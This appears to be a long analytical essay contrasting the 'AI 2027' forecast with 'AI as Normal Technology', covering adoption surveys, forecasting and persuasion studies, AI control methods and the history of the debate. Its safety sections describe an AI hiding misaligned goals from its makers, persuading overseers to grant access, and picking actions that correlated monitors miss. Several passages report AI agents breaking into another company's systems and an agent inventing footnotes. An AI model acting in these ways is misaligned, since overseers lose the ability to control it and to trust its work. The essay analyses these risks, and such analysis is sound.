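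Bick and colleagues describe adoption so far as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI, but the highest rate for any single task is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Only 8 percent of receptionists and information clerks use it, although researchers who predict AI's reach usually rate clerical work as highly exposed. People who do nearly the same job differ in their use of AI even though they have access to much the same models, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and think use may deepen as people gain practice.

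Surveys of firms give lower numbers and are harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about use "in any business function", which includes drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the old question that firms using AI employed 11 percent of American workers, a percentage point fewer than before. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32 percent for the months just after the change. Most of the increase must come from the new wording, since AI use can hardly have tripled in a few weeks.

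The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) allows a fairer comparison, because it covers only months after the change. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent, while 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Firms' expectations were fairly accurate in early 2025, when about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this.

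Each firm counts equally in this measure, whether it is a two-person bakery or a bank, which partly explains why the rate is so far below the 45 percent of workers who use AI. The Census Bureau reports a rate of 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. Employees also use chatbots that their firms have not formally adopted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

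The choice of which firms to survey can change the result even more than the wording of the questions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small firms whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs business programme. Although 86 percent used AI, only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so the 86 percent figure can't be applied to small firms in general.

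Few firms can yet see a financial effect from AI. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025. Workers who say they save time could still be right, because an executive could easily miss a gain of 1 or 2 percent.

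The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent between 2026 and 2028. But 60 percent of the firms expected no effect, so the average depends on a minority that expected larger gains. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, though that was up roughly 50 percent from early 2025.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by February 2026, AI models had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, but AI's economic effects remained muted. It also describes a trial in which AI agents were given three tasks from the writer's own job. One agent, asked to transfer a finished article to a newsletter site, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Someone who has to find and correct such mistakes may save little time. Newer models may make fewer of them, but users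 will still need to confirm this before they stop checking.

The surveys support Alexander's claim that individuals adopt AI without waiting for institutions. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that effects on output lag far behind the number of users. They can't yet show whether the lag will last for decades.

### The three adopters that matter most to AI 2027

Alexander's more basic reply to these averages is that slow adoption by dentists and insurers makes little difference to AI 2027, since the scenario depends mostly on AI companies, the government and the military. He also doubts that hours of use measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

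Alexander's example from government is the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the rates, because people who asked four popular models for a tariff policy got the same odd calculation. The government denied using AI, and the match is weak evidence, since a person in a hurry could have come up with the same crude formula. But the example shows how a staff member's few minutes with a model could affect the whole economy without showing up in a survey of work hours.

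Alexander also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. AI 2027 had not expected this until late 2026. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, though, a contract is closer to deployment than to diffusion, because it doesn't show that officers have changed how they make decisions.

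The evidence for rapid adoption is much stronger for AI companies than for other firms, since AI companies already use their own models for much of their coding. The first half of AI 2027 requires little adoption beyond that. A lab could automate its research even if the Census Bureau kept reporting for several years that about 20 percent of firms use AI. The later events depend more on governments and armies, which would have to trust AI with decisions they now reserve for people.

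Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back the labs by reducing their income. They buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect many more customers. Mint warned that weak business demand had implications for trillions of dollars of spending. If the money ran short before AI could do most of the research, the takeoff would be later or slower. But as long as investors are willing to wait, a lab can keep buying chips even if most of the economy has barely changed how it works.

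## How far could AI surpass people, and could people still control it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will rarely be much more capable than people who have AI tools of their own, so fairly ordinary safeguards can keep it under control. The AI 2027 team expects AI to far surpass people, and thinks those safeguards will then fail unless the AI shares human goals. The dispute about control therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence is possible, or even a meaningful idea.

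### Intelligence or power

Warnings about superintelligence often rank species on a single scale of intelligence and put future AI far beyond humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a way to measure it with one number. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate, which already makes them "superintelligent" by comparison.

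Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a player paired with a program can do little better than play the program's moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and that engineers can already handle those that are. In a nuclear reactor, for example, automatic systems make the fastest adjustments while people remain in charge of the plant.

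In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander responds with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same objections to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size, and a person standing on a train is, in a sense, larger than the train. But everyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Alexander thinks large differences in intelligence are just as clear. Nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

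The parody answers the complaint about measurement well. It answers the point about tools less well, because a person on a train does gain the train's speed. But only the driver can choose where the train goes. Similarly, an AI adds to its users' power only while it does what they want. When Narayanan and Kapoor count AI's abilities as human abilities, they already assume that people can control the AI they use.

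Alexander himself isn't sure that much depends on the definition, since Narayanan and Kapoor go on to discuss dangerously capable AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that a loss of control would require capable AI to acquire a great deal of power and then use it against people. Alignment research tries to prevent the misuse of power, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from acquiring so much power in the first place, a goal they say believers in superintelligence have largely given up on.

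### Why the two sides talk past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that in many areas people already perform close to the limit set by chance. Alexander replies that there is no fixed human level. The best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of 100, and better methods raise the record further. In forecasting, for example, someone writing in 1980 might have put the human limit at the level of professional pundits. Around 1985, the political scientist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", people who predict events unusually well. The forecasting platform Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's predictions.

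In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say that after reading Alexander's argument several times, they still can't tell where he disagrees with them. He treats the improvement in human forecasting as evidence against them, but they had always argued that human ability grows with tools and training. They ask whether he thinks they would expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. They add that the limit on forecasting accuracy can also move, because better polls make better forecasts possible.

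Alexander has a different complaint. He thinks that redefining intelligence hides a difference that ought to be obvious. He asks whether AI could exceed anything people have managed so far, while AI as Normal Technology asks whether it could exceed people who have the tools of the same period. An AI built in 2030 might beat every forecaster of 2025 but only tie with a well-equipped team from 2030, and then each side could claim to have been right.

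### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that could help settle how far AI could surpass people. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can come close to the highest accuracy possible.

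A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows what this would mean. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a 70 percent chance, given everything anyone could know today, a forecast of p has an expected score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

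No forecaster, however intelligent, can remove the 0.21. A team that says 60 percent will score 0.22 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would hardly beat it. But a team that says 30 percent will average 0.37 and has a lot of room to improve. The prediction therefore depends on how close the best people already are to the limit, which nobody knows.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. That spring, in the test closest to the essay's wording, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best AI forecasters on 99 questions about events in the following months. The AI team's average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero is a tie, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in 2025, it was −20.03. The professionals did better on 64 percent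 of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also each outscored every individual AI.

A second test gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

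On 5 September, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus's own forecasters gave an AI a 15 percent chance of winning that cup.

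The cup was a weaker test of the essay's prediction than the spring comparison. It ranked individuals instead of teams, the people who entered were not necessarily the world's best, and luck strongly affects who wins a single tournament. It also covered many subjects besides geopolitics and looked only about four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written before the final result by someone who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

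The same author now thinks human judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If this is why AI has caught up, large amounts of computation improve forecasting more than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

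Even so, their prediction hasn't failed. They predicted that AI might match trained people but wouldn't meaningfully outperform them, and no well-controlled test has found that it does. In the July Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander said he had found no decisive refutation and called the prediction "a great test case". He thought Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research, at least for a while, if AI reached the level of the best people and stopped there. If it kept improving, he thought people should worry that it would do the same in other skills. He expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

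Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but has not yet been shown to do so on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them. Governments often need conditional forecasts to predict what will happen if they adopt a policy.

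The prediction also needs a clearer rule about which tools the human forecasters may use. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional. If a human team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never do worse. The prediction can therefore be proved wrong only if "simple automated tools" excludes such systems.

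### Can AI talk people into anything?

The second prediction is that AI will face the same limit in "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This prediction matters more for safety because an AI that could talk its overseers into anything could get around most safeguards.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They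 chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place. They matched it only when the researchers limited its messages to about 55 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second.

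Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes mainly from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 when it couldn't. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as an important human limitation but didn't expect it to matter in persuasion. At least in text conversations, though, speed seems to give AI an advantage in persuasion, as it does in chess.

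The prediction is about actions, but these three experiments measured opinions. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

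Giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had made this objection to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, pointing out that people often donate voluntarily. The essay appeared a year before the new results, so they didn't devise the objection to dismiss them. The prediction remains largely untested, and a direct test would be hard to justify, because researchers would have to try to talk people into harming themselves. The new study also didn't test teams with simple tools. Each debater wrote alone and couldn't paste in prepared answers, which might have made up some of the difference in speed.

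But an AI could defeat its overseers without persuading anyone to act against their own interest. An engineer might give it access to another database because it offered a plausible reason why this would fix a fault. The opinion results are relevant to requests like that. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

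A trained overseer would be harder to fool than these participants, who had little at stake and talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes. An overseer would know that the request came from an AI and could ask a colleague or check the records. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters in an election campaign, but it would offer little protection if an AI needed someone's approval only once.

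### The case for control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They reject the extremes of leaving safety decisions to the AI and having a person approve everything it does. Requiring approval for everything gives up most of the benefit of automation. In practice, the person starts approving everything without looking, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

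Narayanan and Kapoor find many methods between these extremes, most of them already used in engineering and computer security. Suppose a company uses an AI to pay its suppliers. The company could apply several of these methods without knowing what the AI's goals are. Under the principle of "least privilege", which gives each user only the access a task requires, the AI could prepare payments but not add a new bank account. A circuit breaker could stop all payments when the daily total passed a set amount, and a one-day delay would let staff reverse a mistake. A simpler, more reliable AI could watch for unusual transactions and refer them to a person.

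Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment makes models less offensive and more useful, but they doubt it can prevent misuse. The AI Futures Project post quotes their example of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A model that writes an email usually has no information about how someone will use it. Access to the user's personal information would help, but an attacker could then steal that information through the model. They think email filters and browser warnings offer better protection.

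Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt controls mainly because unreliable AI is bad for business, with regulation to fill the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that competition has often made industries less safe, as in American meatpacking and steamboats, until regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and the pressures are different. That is a large omission when comparing their view with AI 2027, which counts the military among the three most important users of AI.

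### Why the AI 2027 team thinks control will fail

In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In one version of the AI 2027 story, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive because it gives people time to find something better. He also grants that control methods might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but he doubts it will.

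Alexander argues that a hostile superintelligence would break assumptions that ordinary computer security relies on. A company can assume that some of its software, such as a spam filter, is completely trustworthy, that most attackers have limited resources, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal system. He cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that nothing stops Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, but a good password is enough against anyone else. Spy agencies therefore care about their agents' loyalty as well as their computers, and Alexander thinks the best defence is to avoid creating a hostile superintelligence at all.

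AI 2027 makes a similar argument about how people could lose control. In its scenario, a company fails to give its AI the goals it intended, which is possible because alignment remains unsolved, as both sides agree. The AI hides the failure while it helps to build its successors, and rivalry pushes people to give it more authority. Each of these developments makes the others harder to correct.

Backup safeguards protect much better against accidents than against an AI with hidden goals that is looking for gaps. If each of two monitors misses one harmful action in 100, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same actions, in which case the second monitor adds almost no protection. An AI that knew which actions both monitors missed could choose only those.

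One weakness of Alexander's comparison with Mossad is that it assumes AI would have the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to deny it. Mossad is dangerous because it has a state's money, agents and weapons as well as clever staff. An AI with brilliant plans but no access to money, equipment or other computers would be much weaker than an intelligence service.

But people would have to keep denying AI that access even though they would have good commercial reasons to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", and expect the safety risks to discourage companies from going too far. This could work if the first serious failures were small and easy to see, like a crash involving one self-driving car, but not if a misaligned AI behaved well until it had enough power that people could not recover from its first failure.

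In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could see this as a failure of ordinary security, which companies can fix with tighter permissions and better monitoring. The AI 2027 team could answer that OpenAI, a leading AI company, had failed to contain systems still far short of superintelligence.

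## Why did this disagreement displace the one between doomers and dismissers?

The disagreement over how fast AI would change society only partly displaced the one between doomers and dismissers. From mid-2025, columnists and policy writers argued mostly about speed, and many used *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* to represent the two answers. But people kept debating whether AI might kill everyone, and in autumn 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were again arguing publicly about the dangers.

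### What the older quarrel was about

"Doomer" is a nickname for someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, cites a 2023 survey by Katja Grace in which a third to a half of top AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something equally bad.

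The dismissers thought this was hype. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied to an open letter asking AI companies to pause. They wrote that people and companies using automated systems were already causing harm, and that fantasies of an AI apocalypse were a distraction. A month later, The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* argued that people could control the new technology but first had to "stop mythologizing it".

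Doomers and dismissers disagreed about how capable AI would become, how soon, and how dangerous it would be. They usually argued about all three at once, although an answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone can expect superhuman AI within five years and look forward to it. Someone can also think that AI is both overrated and dangerous, because a judge who trusts an inaccurate risk score may jail the wrong person.

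| | How capable? | How soon? | How dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Far beyond people | Often unspecified | Possibly fatal to everyone |
| Dismissers | Much less than companies claim | Not a serious question | Harmful now, through bias and misuse |
| *AI 2027* | Far beyond people | By the end of 2027, in the story | Possibly fatal to everyone |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | As important as electricity | Over decades | Serious, but people can keep control |

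*AI 2027* is close to the doomers' position, with dates added. The bigger change was on the dismissers' side, where the view that AI will transform most work replaced the view that it is hype. Optimists who expected superintelligence to bring paradise had been the doomers' opponents, but the new disagreement put them on the same side because both expect fast change. The Economist's *New normal* grouped them this way when it contrasted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with bold claims of "utopia or apocalypse".

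### How the pair formed

At first, *AI 2027* attracted attention on its own. On 15 May 2025 Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast, Interesting Times, and introduced him as a "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat said the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he had to go back to worrying about tariffs and the new pope. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had reportedly read it too, according to the blog post *On different worldviews*.

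Joshua Rothman then contrasted the two documents in *The New Yorker*. Ethan Zuckerman did much the same on 3 June in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), where he counted Kokotajlo among the "AI prophets" and called *AI as Normal Technology* important but "much less hyped". Kapoor also debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they held eight to ten moderated conversations of this kind in about a year.

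By that summer, the pairing was familiar enough for Alexander to comment on it in the AI Futures Project post. He wrote that circumstances seemed to have "cast us as foils" to Narayanan and Kapoor, and that the public saw those two as the "AI will be slow" people and his team as the "AI will be fast" people. He thought this was a little too simple but close to the truth.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many commentators considered it a dud. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay then rose sharply, although they object that their thesis never depended on models stalling. Three *New York Times* pieces discussed the essay within a week of one another. On 19 August, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu urged Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over superhuman AI and make better use of existing tools. Columns by David Wallace-Wells and Ezra Klein followed on 20 and 24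 August, and *The Economist* ran its article in early September.

On 9 September Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they had renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology. The change moved the newsletter from the debate between doomers and dismissers to the one with AI 2027. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* describes the old project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications", which had been the dismissers' main concern.

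The idea that disappointment with GPT-5 converted the columnists fits Wallace-Wells fairly well. He wrote that calling AI "normal" would have sounded contrarian a year earlier but was starting to look like conventional wisdom. His examples included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who wanted to judge AI by economic growth, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said that AGI was not "a superuseful term".

But Klein was impressed by GPT-5. In his column, syndicated in the Oman Observer as *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025), he suggests that people would have been more amazed if OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI had released o3, a powerful model, only four months before GPT-5. He presents the two forecasts as "two different visions" of the coming years and doubts parts of both. The launch of GPT-5 therefore explains the timing of these columns better than their content.

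### Why the new framing caught on

Wallace-Wells never mentions *AI 2027*. His example of the case for fast change is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence was approaching. So people who expected fast change had a famous text a year before the two forecasts were paired. The debate lacked an equally famous case for slow change by people who took AI seriously.

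By 2025 there was demand for a position between doom and dismissal. According to surveys that Wallace-Wells cites, more than half of Americans had used AI tools, and a third used them every day. A critic could still say that companies exaggerated, but it was hard to tell someone who relied on a chatbot at work that AI was useless. Then the reception of GPT-5 made it harder to believe that superintelligence was imminent. Wallace-Wells wrote that the promised future was "both farther off and already here". Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" probably spread because it explained an impression many readers already had.

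Narayanan and Kapoor had changed their subject more than their views. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell, points out that their book *AI Snake Oil* was already "surprisingly bullish" about generative AI. Its harshest criticism was of older software that supposedly predicts which defendants will reoffend or which applicants will do a job well. Ohm thinks the title describes only half of the book and suspects the publisher's marketing department was responsible for it.

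Both documents also described how AI would change the world and roughly how long this would take. This gave people something to watch for, such as AI speeding up its own research or firms reorganising their work around it. A doomer and a dismisser could argue for years without naming anything that would show which of them was right.

This can't be the whole explanation, because others had made similar arguments without the same success. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, notes that a 2023 paper by Ramani and Wang makes many of the same points about bottlenecks as Narayanan and Kapoor. It came out when the extinction statement was dominating the news, and there was no obvious rival to pair it with.

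Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the shift to luck. Their essay happened to appear twelve days after *AI 2027*, so journalists writing about the future of AI had two long, recent and opposed documents, both free to read. The timing probably mattered most to Rothman and Zuckerman, who wrote within about two months. It can't have mattered much to Wallace-Wells, who used a different text to represent the view that AI will bring rapid change.

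The labels helped too. Ohm thinks "AI as Normal Technology" could catch on like "Code is Law" and "Surveillance Capitalism", which legal scholars use as shorthand for whole theories. He calls the idea of normality a "rhetorical shrink ray" because it makes grand claims seem smaller. It also appeals to people who agree on little else, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators who want to keep their power to regulate AI. Ohm, for example, likes the label but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor say too little about the few investors and companies that stand to gain most from AI.

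Ohm most likes that the label puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the coming decades to be unlike all of history. *On different worldviews*, whose author also leans toward Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view a null hypothesis, the assumption that scientists keep until evidence forces them to drop it. Treating their view as the default makes the essay easy to defend, perhaps too easy, since a prediction that change will take decades needs evidence as much as a prediction that it will take three years.

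The pair may also have suited policymakers. Ohm describes the earlier debate about AGI as a fight between hostile camps with obscure names, and says the rational response for lawyers had been to ignore it. Narayanan presented "AI as Normal Technology" at a World Bank conference on development. The technology publisher O'Reilly recommended treating "normal technology" and "AI singularity" as rival maps that would lead investors and entrepreneurs to different choices. This explanation has the weakest support, though. A conference talk and a vice-president's reported interest show that the documents reached officials, but not that officials had cared about the older debate or had stopped caring about it.

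### Who doesn't fit

One week after Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument would be just as alarming if superintelligence took thirty years, so it doesn't fit naturally into a debate about speed. The book became a bestseller, so plenty of people still wanted to read about the doomers' question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* jokes that Yudkowsky and Soares may already have written the book-length reply that Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have been waiting for.

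The dismissers were also still writing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *The AGI Mythology* in 2025, two years after *The New Yorker* published a piece telling readers to stop mythologizing AI.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are harder to place. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they doubt the dates in *AI 2027*, but their doubts are about what current AI can become. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models can't reason reliably and need to be combined with systems that handle explicit rules and symbols. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence and that AI must learn how the physical world works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. If a company found the method LeCun is looking for, he would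 have less reason to expect a long wait, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect adoption to take decades.

Farrell thinks the two documents leave out most of what matters about AI. He says their dispute is about "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths are shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. AI researchers borrowed the word for language models because the models' polite answers might conceal something much stranger. Farrell's summary is accurate, since the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will have large effects and whether it will pursue disastrous goals of its own.

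Farrell proposes treating AI as a "social technology", comparable to markets and bureaucracies. These, too, are vast systems for processing information that nobody designed as a whole, and they can ruin people without anyone intending it. A market reduces what millions of people know to a price. A baker who sees that flour costs more can buy less of it without hearing about the drought that caused the shortage. Farrell and his collaborators argue that language models do something similar with writing and pictures, condensing what many people have written into answers that others can use.

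Farrell borrows another idea from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who suggested in 2010 that the "singularity", when technology begins to change life beyond all prediction, had already happened and was called the Industrial Revolution. Farrell thinks it is still going on. In his view, new technology spreads slowly because people fight over which changes to allow and who should benefit. He therefore wants to know who gains and loses power as AI spreads, a question that neither document does much to answer. He admits that a reader convinced by *AI 2027* would regard this question as "irrelevant froth". He also says that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about social consequences, and that social scientists aren't yet ready to supply them.

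Critics didn't all see the same two sides in the debate. Farrell quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who rejects both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as "ridiculous extremes". Both phrases come from Narayanan and Kapoor, so Recht's complaint has little to do with *AI 2027*.

Prospect's article adds that AI can be hard to understand however fast it spreads. For about a day in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to most questions, including questions about the weather. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked Grok why, it produced what looked like hidden instructions from its developers, though Zuckerman notes that it could have made these up. When he learned to program more than 40 years ago, a surprising result usually meant the programmer had made a mistake. Chatbot developers now add rule after rule to suppress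 behaviour they never planned. A hospital could take twenty years to adopt such a system and still not know what it would do.

### Is there a middle ground?

In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call each of the two documents a worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. They reject the idea that the two are ends of a spectrum with sensible people in the middle, and say that anyone who takes parts from both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Because the parts of a worldview are so connected, they think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. They also suggest that readers who want a moderate position may find it in their essay, since comparing AI to electricity would count as scepticism only in Silicon Valley.

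Narayanan and Kapoor cite their exchange with Scott Alexander as evidence that the two sides talk past each other. He identified cruxes, or disagreements whose resolution would change a side's overall conclusion, that were quite different from theirs. They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They prefer live conversations that both sides can edit before publication, because that format makes it easier to ask a stupid question.

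*On different worldviews* describes the difference as one of focus. *AI 2027* puts AI at the centre and asks what it will do to the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor start with the world and ask how AI will fit into it. The post adds that this difference affects what people study. Researchers with the first outlook test models for dangerous abilities and try to prevent an AI takeover. Those with the second study adoption and ways to make society more resilient, though the author isn't sure this outlook inspires much research.

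A compromise quoted in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario* tests the objection. It suggests that AI may become something like AGI for coding, text and video but remain a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning. The compromise doesn't address whether AI that could do all of a company's coding would speed up research enough to master the other tasks as well. Alexander's team thinks it would, while Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the lab would remain. Anyone who adopts the compromise still has to choose between these answers, so the objection succeeds in this case.

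The disagreement leaves room for mixed views. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument and doubt their argument about safety. A reader can also be unsure which worldview is right without being inconsistent. Someone who gives *AI 2027* a 20 percent chance of being broadly correct can prepare for both futures, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire still buys insurance. The two teams later found enough common ground to write an essay together.

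### How long the framing lasted

A year later, people were still debating whether AI was normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, Thompson (2026) argued that the most urgent disputes about AI policy come from this disagreement. He pointed out that bubbles and monopolies are normal for a new technology, as the railways and Standard Oil showed, and so is a dangerous early period before regulators catch up. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American unemployment was still below 5 percent. Thompson admired *AI as Normal Technology* but asked what would follow if it was wrong. For the other side, he cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that AI reaches recursive self-improvement by 2028.

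Clark took up the same word two weeks later in a lecture at Oxford. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 458* that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as much as he expects. He compares an AI that builds its successor to a 3D printer that can print a better print head for itself, and challenges his audience to explain how the world could stay normal. The changes he expects include an unprecedented economic boom, tiny firms that do the work of 10,000 people, and much faster science.

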